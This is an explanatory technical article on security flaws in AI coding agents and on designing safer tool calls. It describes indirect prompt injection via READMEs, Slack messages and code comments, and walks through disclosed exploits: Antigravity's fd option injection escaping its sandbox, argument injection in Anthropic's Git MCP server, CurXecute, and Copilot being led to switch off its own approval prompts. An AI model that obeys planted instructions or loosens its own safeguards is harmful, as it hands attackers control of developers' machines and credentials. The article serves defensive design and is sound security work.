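# Security flaws in AI coding tools and how to design tools that agents can call safely

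## How a coding agent turns text into actions

A coding agent is a language model and surrounding software that together carry out programming tasks by calling tools. Examples include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Cursor, Google's Antigravity and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot in the editor VS Code. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project, edits files, runs the tests and reports back. Many of these agents run on the developer's own machine and under the developer's account, which gives them wide access. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command that the user could type.

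Coding agents also read a lot of text written by strangers, such as README files, bug reports, web pages and the source code of downloaded packages. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers found many cases in which such text, or a settings file that came with a project, made an agent run code chosen by an attacker. This is usually called remote code execution, meaning that an attacker's code runs on a machine the attacker does not control. Following one harmless request through an agent shows where such attacks get in and where a designer can stop them.

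### One request, step by step

Suppose the user types "find the configuration files". The sentence goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness offers the model tools, checks its requests and carries them out. The model only takes in and produces text, so it can't access the disk directly.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the Codex harness next assembles a prompt that ends with the user's sentence. Before that sentence, the harness puts general instructions for the model, definitions of the available tools, a description of the limits on shell commands, any standing instructions from the user, and the current folder. A tool definition consists of a name, a description in plain English and a list of parameters. The shell tool, for example, takes a command, a working directory and a time limit.

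The model converts all this into tokens (numbered fragments of text) and generates further tokens, which amount either to a final answer or to a tool call: a structured request that names a tool and gives values for its parameters. For the configuration files, the request might look like this:

```json
{ "tool": "find_files", "parameters": { "pattern": "*config*", "folder": "." } }
```

Nothing has happened on the machine yet. The harness parses the request, decides whether to allow it, and if so starts a program that walks through the folders and compares file names. The program returns a list of paths, which the harness appends to the conversation. The harness then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which may now call a tool to open one of the files. This cycle is the agent loop. According to Bolin, it can repeat hundreds of times for a single user request. It ends when the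 model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

The `find_files` tool above is a native tool, a function built into the harness, and the harness turns its two values into a real command. A harness can instead give the model a shell and let it write the command itself, for instance `find . -name "*config*"`. A shell command can do almost anything, so the harness has to determine what the command would do before deciding whether to allow it. Two short values look much easier to check, but they still need checking. Antigravity's file-search tool passed its pattern straight to the program behind it, which an attacker could use to run code, according to The Hacker News. Google repaired the flaw in February 2026, before the report was published.

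### Why the model follows instructions in a README

The user's request, the project's files and the results of earlier tool calls all reach the model as one text. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* shows this with a question about a bug report. VS Code sends the system's instructions, the user's question and the tool's result as separate, labelled entries, and the server combines them into a single text prompt before the model runs. Codex also labels each entry with a role that indicates how much weight it should carry. Training can teach a model to respect such labels most of the time, but nothing in the model's computation enforces them.

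Now suppose one of the configuration files has a comment containing an instruction for any AI tool that reads it to send the file to an outside address. The agent opens the file to answer the user's question about configuration. The comment enters the conversation with the rest of the file, and the model may respond with a tool call that carries out the instruction. This is called prompt injection. The model reads instructions hidden in other content and follows them as if the user had given them.

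Prompt injection can be direct or indirect, and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives an example of each. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, the user asks for something innocent, such as a summary of a web page, and the page contains the attacker's instructions. The direct form mostly concerns public chatbots. A coding agent's user is normally its owner, so for these tools "prompt injection" nearly always means the indirect form. The instructions can arrive in a README, an issue (a bug report or request on a site such as GitHub), a code comment, or a reply from an MCP server (a program that offers tools to an agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol).

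Confusion between data and instructions is an old problem in software. The best-known case is SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as part of a command. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, argues that comparing the two misleads engineers. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so the database engine can never interpret the data as a command. A language model can't keep them separate in this way, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary one, but he argues that with a language model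 they can only make the trick less likely and reduce the damage it does.

Attackers can still get models to follow planted instructions, although models seem to be getting better at ignoring them. GitHub's researcher observed that models often did not follow such instructions right away, but extra tricks worked reliably even on the most resistant model tested. Those were 2025 models, and newer ones may be more resistant, but the defences built around models also have a poor record. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reviewed 18 defences and found that most stopped fewer than half of sophisticated adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. The figures come from earlier studies with different set-ups, so the 50 per cent mark is rough. Even a far better rate would leave a problem, because an attacker can plant text in thousands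 of public projects at almost no cost and may need to succeed on only one machine.

Designers are safer assuming that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions. David C recommends judging the possible harm as if the attacker could use the agent's tools directly. This makes the software that handles the model's requests responsible for defence, instead of the model.

### Four places to stop an action

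A designer can stop an action at four places between the tool call and its effect: parameter validation, rules on files and commands, the approval prompt, and the sandbox. The request for configuration files passes each in turn.

Validation checks that each value is one the tool should accept. The pattern should be a file-name pattern, the folder should be inside the workspace (the project folder in which the agent is meant to work), and neither value should look like an option of the search program. These checks take little computation and need no attention from the user. They do little to protect a shell tool, because its main parameter is a command and almost any string is a valid command.

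Rules determine which files and commands the agent may use, often through an allowlist of what may run without asking and a denylist of what may not run. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. Its harness also has a built-in list of read-only commands, which includes a plain `find`, so our search runs at once. In the mode where the user reviews actions, Claude Code asks before running a `find` command with an option that deletes files or starts other programs. Anthropic stresses in its documentation that the harness, not the model, enforces these rules. Instructions in a project file can change what the model attempts but not what the harness permits. The rules are weak because they match the text of a command, and a command that runs the same program can be spelled differently, so Anthropic warns that a rule against a command is not a security boundary around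 the program.

An approval prompt is the harness's request for the user's permission before it carries out a particular action. Only the user knows what the task was, but the prompts interrupt them, sometimes dozens of times an hour, and vendors have begun to have a second model review actions instead. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it judges risky. Codex sends approval requests to the user by default and offers a reviewing agent as an option. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers that offered little transparency or control. A reviewing model also brings back part of the original problem, because it is a language model too and attackers can adapt to it.

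The sandbox limits what a process can read, write or contact, and the operating system or a virtual machine enforces those limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what a command can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent has to stop and ask. By default, Codex on a developer's machine gives commands no network access and lets them write only in the workspace, which includes temporary folders. The search for configuration files can run within these limits. If the planted comment then leads the model to write an upload command, the sandbox blocks the connection, however the command is worded.

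Bolin notes, however, that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Designers also sometimes describe a request for the user's approval as a boundary. When the user reviews its actions, Claude Code asks before its file tools leave the folder where it started, but Anthropic points out that an approved shell command can write anywhere the user's account can.

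All four checks would be easier to design if an agent had fewer rights. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) identifies the underlying weakness as ambient authority, which means that an agent can often act on a resource in its sandbox just by naming it. The paper proposes a harness that sets the limits of a task from trusted input before the agent reads any project files, and that keeps the resulting permissions outside the model's text. A request to find configuration files would then permit searching and reading but not uploading. The planted comment could still lead to a tool call, but the call would have no effect. Such designs are still mostly research. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposals for permissions that users can set. Twelve enforce their policies without relying on a model's judgement, but none fully combines such enforcement with formally defined policies and little work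 for the user.

### Attacks that bypass the model

The injection attacks described so far succeed only if the model follows the stranger's instructions. Settings attacks bypass the model, so they can work even if it resists every injection. Software projects carry settings for the tools that open them, and some of these settings contain commands. For example, a settings file may contain the command that starts an MCP server, and Claude Code's hooks are shell commands that run at set points in a session. If the harness reads such a file when the user opens a project and runs the commands in it, the project's author has executed code on the user's machine before the user types anything.

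The standard defence is workspace trust, in which the user confirms once that a project folder is safe. VS Code opens untrusted folders in a restricted mode that stops tasks from running automatically and disables some extensions, including Copilot's chat. Claude Code applies a project's prohibitions immediately, since they can only restrict what it does, but it doesn't grant the permissions in the project's settings until the user accepts a trust dialog. However, no dialog appears when a script starts Claude Code, and Anthropic advises users to decide beforehand what an unfamiliar project may run.

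A reviewer has to ask about both kinds of attack, because a defence against one may be useless against the other. Most of the proposals in Michael and Roesner's survey that state a threat model treat the agent as the adversary, because injection or error may misdirect it. A system that inspects tool calls for this reason can't catch a program that the harness starts directly from a settings file, because there is no tool call to inspect. Workspace trust does little against injection, because a developer may rightly trust a project and still ask the agent to read a bug report filed by a stranger. The attacks can also be combined. In one of GitHub's tests, planted text led the model to change a settings file, and VS Code immediately ran the new command.

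### What an attacker gains

A developer's machine is more valuable to an attacker than most computers. It holds source code, which may be secret and may reveal further flaws. It usually also holds credentials, such as access tokens for code-hosting sites, keys for cloud services, and passwords for test databases. Many of these are stored in ordinary files that any program running under the user's account can read. An attacker who copies a cloud key can use it without the laptop to reach any servers and data it gives access to.

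Some developers can also publish software. A token for a package registry lets its holder release a new version of a library, and a signing key makes a release look genuine to the computers that install it. An attacker who obtains either can send malicious code to everyone who updates, so a mistake in one agent session may affect people who have never used a coding agent.

The access may also outlast the session. The Hacker News reports that Cisco discovered an attack on Claude Code that persisted across projects and restarts by altering the agent's memory files and the user's shell configuration.

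### How flaws are named and scored

Published reports label these flaws with CVE and CWE numbers. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one flaw, and the product's vendor often assigns it. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) number identifies a kind of mistake. For instance, CWE-78 covers input that a shell reads as an additional command, and CWE-88 covers input that a program reads as one of its own options. If agents from three vendors contain the same kind of mistake, the flaws may have three CVE numbers but share one CWE number.

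The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. For example, CVE-2026-21520, an injection flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, has a score of 7.5. A formula calculates the score from answers to set questions about whether the flaw can be exploited over a network or only locally, how difficult the attack is, whether the attacker needs an account, whether a user has to do something, and how much the attack would harm confidentiality, integrity and availability.

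One flaw can have several scores because the vendor, the researcher who found it and a public database may each answer these questions separately. The answers are unusually debatable for coding agents. For example, if a malicious project runs code with the user's full rights once the user opens it, one scorer may call the attack local because the code starts in a program on the user's machine, while another may call it a network attack because the project came from the internet. Version 3.1 of the system multiplies the ease of attack by 0.55 for a local attack and by 0.85 for a network attack. With every other answer the same (an easy attack, no account needed, one action by the user, the greatest harm on all three counts), the local reading gives 7.8 and the network reading gives 8.8. If a scorer also decides that the user's ordinary request to the agent does not count as participation in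 the attack, the 8.8 rises to 9.8. Version 4.0 calculates the score differently and can produce another number from the same facts. Advisories usually print the answers beside the score in a short code called the vector, and two flaws are easier to compare by their vectors than by their scores.

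## Passing model-written values to other programs

A native tool often runs another program, such as a search program or the version-control program git. The harness's developers write most of the command in advance, but this makes the tool safer than a shell only if the other program interprets each value from the model as the developers intended. In several coding tools, an attacker could supply a value that the program interpreted differently.

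### The file search in Antigravity

Antigravity's native tool `find_by_name` searches for files and folders. In April 2026 the security company Pillar Security reported that an attacker could use it to run code. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) explains how. The tool has seven parameters, including the folder to search, a maximum depth, a list of file extensions and a `Pattern`, which should hold all or part of the file name. The harness passed the pattern to fd, a fast alternative to the standard Unix program `find`.

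Like most command-line programs, fd accepts options, which change what it does, and plain data, such as the text to search for. It recognises an option by its leading hyphen. Antigravity's harness didn't check the search pattern for a leading hyphen, so fd read any pattern that had one as an option. One option runs a chosen program on the files the search finds. With the right pattern, a call to the search tool could therefore start a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and have it run a file from the workspace.

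The attacker could name a program in the pattern but couldn't add arguments for it, because spaces counted as ordinary characters. However, Antigravity let the agent create files in the workspace freely, and a file can hold a command of any length. Lisichkin demonstrated this with a prompt that had the agent create a file containing a command that opens the calculator, and then search for files with that file's extension. The search found the file, fd passed it to a shell, and the calculator opened. The agent had permission for both actions, and a user who saw only "create a file" and "search for a file" would have had little reason to worry.

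Lisichkin typed the instructions himself in that demonstration, but he notes that comments in a source file from a public repository could carry them too.

Antigravity's Secure Mode, which The Hacker News calls Strict Mode, restricts network access, blocks writes outside the workspace and runs commands in a sandbox. CyberScoop describes it as Google's highest security setting for its agents. Lisichkin's attack worked with this mode on and automatic command execution off. The harness applied the mode's limits to shell commands, but it classed `find_by_name` as a native tool and ran it before checking those limits. fd therefore started without them, and so did the shell it launched, because a new process normally inherits its parent's limits.

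Antigravity's rules for commands didn't apply to native tools, so its harness let fd start other programs without the user's approval. The same search requested as a shell command might have been harder to exploit, since a harness can ask the user to approve dangerous options, as Claude Code does with `find`.

Lisichkin identifies two root causes. The harness accepted any string as a pattern, and it didn't put an end-of-options marker before the pattern. The marker is two hyphens on their own (`--`), and fd, like many Unix programs, treats everything after it as data. Lisichkin reported the flaw on 7 January 2026. Google accepted the report on 24 January, marked the flaw as fixed on 28 February and awarded a bounty on 26 March. Pillar published the details on 20 April.

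### Command injection and argument injection

Lisichkin calls the flaw command injection, but his observation about spaces suggests argument injection. In command injection, a shell treats part of the input as an additional command, while in argument injection, a program treats input that the caller meant as plain data as one of its own options. The distinction matters because the usual fix for command injection does not prevent argument injection.

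Command injection needs a shell. A harness can start fd by joining `fd` and the pattern into one string and passing it to a shell, which interprets any special characters in the string. A semicolon, for instance, separates commands, so a pattern containing a semicolon can add another command.

The usual repair is to leave out the shell and start the program with a list of arguments. On macOS and Linux, the operating system hands each item in the list to the program unchanged, and a semicolon is then just another character. But the program still goes through its list looking for options, and it will find one if the attacker has put it there. Here are three ways to start fd in the programming language Python:

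```python
subprocess.run("fd " + pattern, shell=True)     # shell string
subprocess.run(["fd", pattern])                 # argument list
subprocess.run(["fd", "--", check(pattern)])    # list, marker and validation
```

In the last line, `check` stands for a function that accepts only letters, digits, dots, underscores and hyphens, and rejects any pattern that starts with a hyphen. The table gives the results for three patterns. The second is meant to print "hello", and the third is fd's option for printing its version number.

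| Pattern | Shell string | Argument list | Argument list with marker and validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `config` | fd lists files with "config" in their names | fd lists the same files | fd lists the same files |
| `config; echo hello` | fd searches for "config", then the shell prints "hello" | fd looks for a name containing the whole text and normally finds none | `check` refuses the pattern and fd never starts |
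| `--version` | fd prints its version number | fd prints its version number | `check` refuses the pattern and fd never starts |

The argument list fixes the second row but not the third. Printing a version number is harmless, but an attacker would pick a different option. The marker alone would also have fixed the third row, since fd would have looked for a file with `--version` in its name. Having both helps if a later code change removes one.

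A shell would normally have split Antigravity's pattern at the spaces. The pattern stayed whole, so the harness was probably already using an argument list or quoting the value for a shell. Neither would have stopped the attack. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has a similar tool with a different flaw. *The Classic Bug*, a post on the site DEV Community, describes command injection in the text search of OpenCode's optional server mode. An argument list should prevent that kind of attack.

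Argument lists have two further limits. On Windows, a new program receives a single string and splits it into arguments itself, so keeping the arguments separate depends on the calling program and the new one following the same rules. And a list of permitted programs doesn't help if a permitted program can start others. The security company OX Security got past such lists in two products by putting commands into the arguments of permitted programs, as the Russian magazine Хакер reported in *В MCP нашли критическую уязвимость, но в Anthropic называю ее «ожидаемым поведением»* (2026).

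### Anthropic's Git server

One of Anthropic's reference MCP servers, which other developers use directly or copy from, gives an agent access to git. Its `git_diff` tool compares the current files with another version of the project, which the `target` parameter should name. The security company Cyata found that the server passed this value straight to git (*How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server*).

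Git has an option that writes the result of a comparison to a file. If the target was that option and a path, git overwrote the file at that path. The comparison was usually empty, so the file lost its contents. An attacker could trigger this through prompt injection. The server called git through GitPython, a Python library that by default starts git with an argument list and no shell. This is the standard protection against command injection, but it left the server open to argument injection.

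MITRE's (2025) official record lists the flaw as CVE-2025-68144 and classes it as CWE-88, argument injection. It also lists a second affected tool, `git_checkout`. The severity score is 6.3 (medium) under version 4.0 of the scoring system. The vector in the record shows no impact on the server itself. For other systems, it shows a high impact on integrity, a low impact on availability and none on confidentiality.

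The repaired server rejects any target that starts with a hyphen and uses git to check that the value names a real version before running the comparison. The end-of-options marker from the fd example, `--`, would not have worked here because `git diff` uses it to separate versions from file names, so git would have read a target placed after it as a file name. Git added a separate marker, `--end-of-options`, in 2019 for such cases. A designer has to look up how each program separates options from data, since the convention varies even among common tools.

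Cyata found two related flaws in the same server. The user could configure it for one repository (a project folder whose history git records), but the server never checked that the path in a tool call matched the configured one, so the model could reach any repository on the machine. One of the server's tools could also create a repository in any folder. Combined with a tool that writes files, these flaws allowed code execution. Git lets a repository's settings name commands that run whenever someone adds a file to the next recorded version. Cyata had the agent create a repository, write such a setting into it and then add a file, and git ran the command. The Antigravity attack also depended on a second tool that could write files, so a reviewer who tests each tool alone may miss the combination.

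Cyata sent Anthropic its first report, which covered only the path problems, on 24 June 2025, and it was marked "informative" the next day. On 6 July Cyata sent a second report with the `git_diff` flaw and the route to code execution. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July, accepted it on 10 September and committed a fix on 17 December. MITRE's record lists 2025.12.17 as the first safe version, but Cyata and a later advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), list 2025.12.18, so 2025.12.18 or later is the safer choice.

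Even a value that passes a format check may not mean what the harness expects. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) describes a plugin installation flaw in which a correctly formed version identifier could lead to different code from what a reviewer had approved. The agents requested a particular version but didn't check that they had received it. When the exact result matters, the harness should check it as well as the request.

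A harness can also mishandle values that the model didn't write. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in how Codex parsed arguments for git commands. An attacker could run code with the user's rights, but only if the user opened a malicious folder. OpenAI has released a fix.

### A web address that PowerShell ran as a command

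The flaw that Pillar disclosed in OpenCode on 19 October 2026 also needed no action by the model. OpenCode can connect to remote MCP servers, some of which require the developer to sign in. The server supplies the address of the sign-in page, and OpenCode opens it in the developer's browser. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) explains that on Windows, and in the Linux environment that runs inside Windows, OpenCode passed the address to a helper package named `open`. The helper inserted the address into a command for PowerShell, a Windows shell, without escaping it (marking its special characters as plain text). PowerShell then ran any command in the address with the developer's rights. The flaw didn't exist on macOS or ordinary Linux, where OpenCode opened the browser without a shell.

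The attack worked only if the developer had added a remote server and then started the sign-in while the attacker controlled that server. Having the server in the settings or opening a session did not trigger it. The server could have been legitimate when the developer added it, since an attacker could take it over later or acquire its domain name after the owner let it lapse.

A common defence for links from strangers is to check that the address starts with `http` or `https`. This blocks addresses that point to local files or launch other applications. It did not help against this flaw, because the check covers only the start of the address and the command can come later. The standard for web addresses permits dollar signs, semicolons, ampersands and parentheses, which all have special meanings in PowerShell, so a valid HTTPS address can contain a PowerShell command.

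Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, fixed the flaw on 28 September in version 1.18.33. The new version checks the start of the address and, more importantly, uses a newer release of `open`. Someone had reported `open`'s behaviour on Windows as an injection risk in 2023, and version 11 corrected it by quoting the address so that PowerShell reads it as text, but OpenCode had stayed on an older release. The flaw affects every OpenCode release from 1.0.137 to 1.18.32, and automatic scanners won't report it, so anyone who runs OpenCode on Windows should check the version number by hand.

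Scanners rely on public advisories, and Anomaly published none. It also didn't request a CVE number, and it described the change containing the fix as a reorganisation of the code for opening browsers. Pillar had reported the flaw privately on 29 August and later asked Anomaly to reconsider. According to Pillar, Anomaly replied that a malicious MCP server is outside its threat model (the attackers it intends to defend against). OpenCode's security policy describes user-configured MCP servers as "outside our trust boundary". Anomaly has published advisories for several other OpenCode flaws this year.

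This position makes sense for local MCP servers. A local server runs on the developer's machine, often with all the developer's rights, so a malicious one can do damage without a flaw in OpenCode. A remote server runs on someone else's machine. A developer who adds one lets it offer tools and receive whatever data the agent sends, which is already a considerable risk, but does not agree to let it run programs locally. A remote server could do that in OpenCode only because the helper handled the address incorrectly.

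Other projects have treated the same mistake as a vulnerability. In July 2025, an almost identical flaw in the proxy program mcp-remote received the number CVE-2025-6514. JFrog pointed out that an attacker on the local network could exploit it by intercepting an unencrypted connection, even if the server's owner was honest. A month later, the maintainers of a smaller tool, openmcp-client, fixed a flaw in the same kind of `open` call. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58062* (2025) classes that flaw as command injection and scores it 7.3. In September 2025, Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (2025) showed that a malicious server could also take control of a user's computer through Claude Code and Gemini CLI, because many programs that connect to MCP servers didn't validate what the servers sent during sign-in. By 2026, the developers of a coding agent had good reason to expect this attack.

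Pillar's proposed severity for the OpenCode flaw, 9.8 out of 10, is more open to dispute. Under version 3.1 of the scoring system, an attack that requires any action by the user can't score above 9.6. If Pillar used that version, it didn't count starting the sign-in as a user action. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attack needs no further interaction or consent once the sign-in has begun, which is a reason to score it that way. But the developer does have to start the sign-in, and a scorer who counts that step would give a lower score.

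Pillar advises developers not to pass untrusted addresses through a shell, but to start the program directly and pass the address as an argument. This would have prevented the OpenCode flaw, but it would not have been enough in Antigravity, where the dangerous value was one of the program's own options.

### Checking one parameter

Designers can apply the lessons from these cases one parameter at a time. Antigravity's `Pattern` parameter is a good example because it must accept text that designers can't list in advance.

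It helps to begin by making the parameter's type as narrow as the task allows. A tool definition can require a whole number, or a word from a fixed list, and an attacker can do very little with either. Antigravity's `MaxDepth` can be a number and its `Type` can be one of a few words. A search pattern has to be a string, but the definition can still limit its length and characters:

```json
{
  "pattern": {
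    "type": "string",
    "maxLength": 100,
    "pattern": "^[A-Za-z0-9._][A-Za-z0-9._-]*$"
  },
  "type": { "enum": ["file", "folder", "any"] }
}
```

The long expression allows letters, digits, dots, underscores and hyphens, but the first character can't be a hyphen. The definition specifies what the model should write, but the model may still write something else, especially if an attacker has influenced it. So the harness has to check every value against the definition before using it.

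If a value fails the test, the harness should refuse it rather than try to repair it. Removing the first hyphen from `--version`, for example, leaves `-version`, which still begins with a hyphen. Refusing does little harm, because the harness can return an error message and the model can try again with a different value. Where possible, the test should also check what a value means, as the repaired Git server does when it uses git to check that a version exists. Strict rules can also block legitimate values. Some web projects have square brackets in their file names, and the rule above would make it impossible to find those files by their full names. A designer who needs to allow more characters has to rely more on the next step.

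That step is to separate options from data. For fd, two hyphens before the pattern are enough, though they protect only the values that come after them. In the text-search program ripgrep, the `-e` option takes the next argument as the pattern even if it starts with a hyphen. Two hyphens don't work reliably before a folder name in the traditional `find`, but the harness can put `./` before a relative path so that it can't start with a hyphen.

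The designer may be able to avoid these details by not starting a program at all. Most programming languages have library functions that search folders and compare names inside the harness's own process. Such a function has no command line, so an attacker can't inject options, and it can't start another program unless someone wrote it to do so. The harness's developers may lose some speed or convenience. For example, Antigravity's tool uses fd partly because fd skips files that the project tells git to ignore. But fd gets this feature from a Rust library, which a harness written in Rust could call directly.

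A library call is only an improvement if the library doesn't start a shell itself. OpenCode's developers had only passed a single value to the `open` library through an ordinary function call. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* warns about such third-party helpers for opening browsers and describes standard library equivalents, such as Python's `webbrowser`, as generally safer. Designers who depend on a helper should check what it does on each operating system and keep it up to date.

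Finally, the harness should apply the same policy to a native tool as to a shell command with the same effect. In Antigravity, that would have meant running fd inside the sandbox and applying the command rules to its options. Approval should also depend on a tool's effects, because a user who approves a tool agrees to what its name and description suggest, and the tool may be able to do more. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes such a case in Puppeteer, a reference server that lets an agent control a browser. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the server start other programs, and the harness doesn't block this because the developer has already approved web browsing. The maintainers archived the server in May 2025 and don't plan to repair it, so the only safe course is to remove it.

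### Whether isolation can replace validation

Citing the Antigravity flaw, Lisichkin argues that the industry has to move beyond sanitisation, the cleaning or rejection of dangerous input, towards "execution isolation", in which a tool runs inside limits that hold whatever its input is. One weakness of validation is that it has to be right for every parameter of every tool. The people who write it need to know the options of each program behind those tools, including any added in new releases, while a sandbox can be set up without that knowledge.

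Isolation would have greatly reduced the harm in Antigravity. If the harness had started fd under Secure Mode's limits, the attacker's script would have had restricted network access and could have changed nothing outside the workspace. But it would still have run, and it could have altered the project's source code, which the developer might later publish or run outside the sandbox. Similarly, if the Git server had had write access only to the repository, it could not have emptied the user's personal settings files, but it could still have emptied any file in the project. A harness's sandbox may not cover such a server at all, and Codex's does not.

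Sandboxing the agent's tools would probably have made no difference in OpenCode, because OpenCode itself opened the browser during sign-in, outside any tool call. A designer could confine the helper that launches the browser, but the helper would still need access to the developer's normal browser, outside the sandbox, to show the sign-in page. The fix was correct quoting, and Pillar's advice for preventing similar flaws also concerns how to pass the value, not where to run the program.

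Lisichkin is right that validation should not be the only barrier between an injected instruction and the user's machine. But both root causes he names are failures to handle a value correctly, and fixing them takes a few lines of code. Isolation is better understood as a way to limit the damage when such a fix is missing or wrong. It also has to be switched on. Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings* describes a sandbox mode that covers "agent tools" in general, not just terminal commands. This is the broader coverage Lisichkin's argument calls for, but it is off by default.

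A harness can also leave the model in control of its own sandbox. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Openclaude package* (2026), the shell tool of the coding agent OpenClaude had a parameter that turned off its sandbox, and the model could set it under the default settings. An attacker who misled the model could therefore get it to turn off the sandbox with an ordinary tool call.

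## Restricting which files an agent can create or change

An agent that can write to the file that sets its limits can loosen them without a special parameter. Writing a file can also cause a command to run, even though the write itself runs nothing. Many programs on a developer's machine take commands from text files, and some watch those files for changes. If the agent puts a command in such a file, another program will run it with the developer's rights, often outside the limits that the harness sets for shell commands.

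### Files that other programs run

A file is execution-sensitive if another program will later run its contents or use them to decide what to run. These kinds matter most for coding agents:

| Kind of file | Example | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor tasks | `.vscode/tasks.json` | The editor runs the commands listed as tasks | When the developer starts a task, or when the folder opens if the task is set up that way |
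| Editor settings | `.vscode/settings.json` | The editor changes its behaviour, which can include which programs it starts and when its agent asks for approval | Often as soon as the file changes |
| MCP settings | `.cursor/mcp.json` | The harness starts each listed server with the command given for it | When a new entry appears or the project opens, depending on the harness |
| Git configuration | `.git/config` | Git runs commands named in certain settings | During ordinary operations, such as fetching or checking for changed files |
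| Git hooks | `.git/hooks/pre-commit` | Git runs the file as a script | At set points, such as before it records a new version |
| Shell start-up files | `~/.zshrc`, `~/.bashrc` | The shell runs every line | When the developer opens a new terminal |
| Agent instruction files | `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` | The harness adds the text to the prompt, and the model may follow it | At the start of a session |

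One file write can give an attacker lasting access. Check Point Research found that Cursor ran an approved MCP server's command every time the developer reopened the project. A sentence planted in an instruction file works as a prompt injection in every later session that loads the file, even though the file contains no commands for the computer to run.

A file's name does not always show whether it is sensitive. In May 2026, GitHub (2026) disclosed a flaw in Copilot CLI, its terminal agent, that involved a bare repository nested inside a project. A bare repository holds git's records without a working copy of the files, and its settings file is called `config`. One setting, `core.fsmonitor`, can specify a program that git runs to find changed files. A rule that protects `.git/config` would not match this file, although git can run commands set in either file.

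Ordinary source code also runs eventually. An agent that adds a line to a test and then runs the tests has run that line. A list of protected files can't prevent this, because writing and testing code is the agent's job, so command rules and the sandbox have to deal with it. The files in the table need separate treatment because a program may act on them without anyone deciding to run anything. Some files fall in between, such as a JavaScript project's `package.json`, which lists the libraries the project needs but can also contain commands that run when the developer installs them.

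### CurXecute: a new file needed no approval

Cursor's agent could write files in the workspace without asking, except for dotfiles, whose names begin with a dot and which usually hold settings. NVD's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that this exception covered only edits to existing dotfiles, so the agent could create new ones without approval. If a project had no `.cursor/mcp.json`, an attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent create the file with a server entry in it. Cursor then ran the command in that entry.

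The security group Aim Labs discovered the flaw and named it CurXecute. In *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, its researcher Abu (2025) describes an attack through Slack. The developer has connected Cursor to Slack with an MCP server, and the attacker posts a message in a public channel. When the developer's agent fetches the message, it follows instructions in the text to "improve" the MCP settings by adding a server. Cursor immediately ran the command in each new server entry without asking for confirmation. The command in Abu's example only creates an empty file, but Cursor would have run any other command too.

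Abu places the settings file in the user's home folder, where it applies to every project, whereas in the NVD entry it is in the workspace. He also says that Cursor did show the user a suggested edit but had already written it to disk, so the command ran even if the user rejected the suggestion. A rule that covers new files as well as existing ones fixes the failure in NVD's account, but fixing the one in Abu's requires the harness to hold back the write until the user decides.

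The sources also disagree about which version contains the fix. Abu gives 1.3 and NVD gives 1.3.9, so 1.3.9 or later is the safer choice. Abu and SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor* report a severity score of 8.6, while Tenable (2025) lists 9.8. Tenable's vector doesn't count the user's request to the agent as participation in the attack.

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately on 7 July 2025, and Cursor merged a patch the next day. In its advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek, Cursor said that the flaw could lead to code execution "if chained with a separate prompt injection vulnerability". A designer who assumes that injection will sometimes succeed would treat the unguarded write as the flaw, whereas Cursor's wording makes the injection sound like a second mistake that could also be fixed.

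### Copilot could switch off its own approval prompts

GitHub Copilot's agent could remove its own restrictions by writing a setting that contained no command. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post on a security researcher's blog, explains how this worked in VS Code in the summer of 2025. Copilot's agent mode could create and change files in the workspace without approval, and its edits went straight to disk. VS Code reads a project's settings from `.vscode/settings.json`, and one available setting, `chat.tools.autoApprove`, turned off every approval prompt for the agent's tools. VS Code's developers had marked the setting as experimental, but ordinary installations included it.

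A planted instruction could tell the agent to turn this setting on, and VS Code applied the change immediately. The agent could then run shell commands without asking. The researcher demonstrated this by having the agent open the calculator. The attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux.

The researcher reported the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem and fixed it in its August updates. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had also reported it.

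Copilot's approval prompts, however well designed, could not protect the user while the agent could change the setting that turned them off. The harness should therefore store the settings that control an agent where the agent's file tools can't write, such as the user's own settings folder, and ignore any copies in the workspace. VS Code could then have kept the auto-approve setting for users who wanted it.

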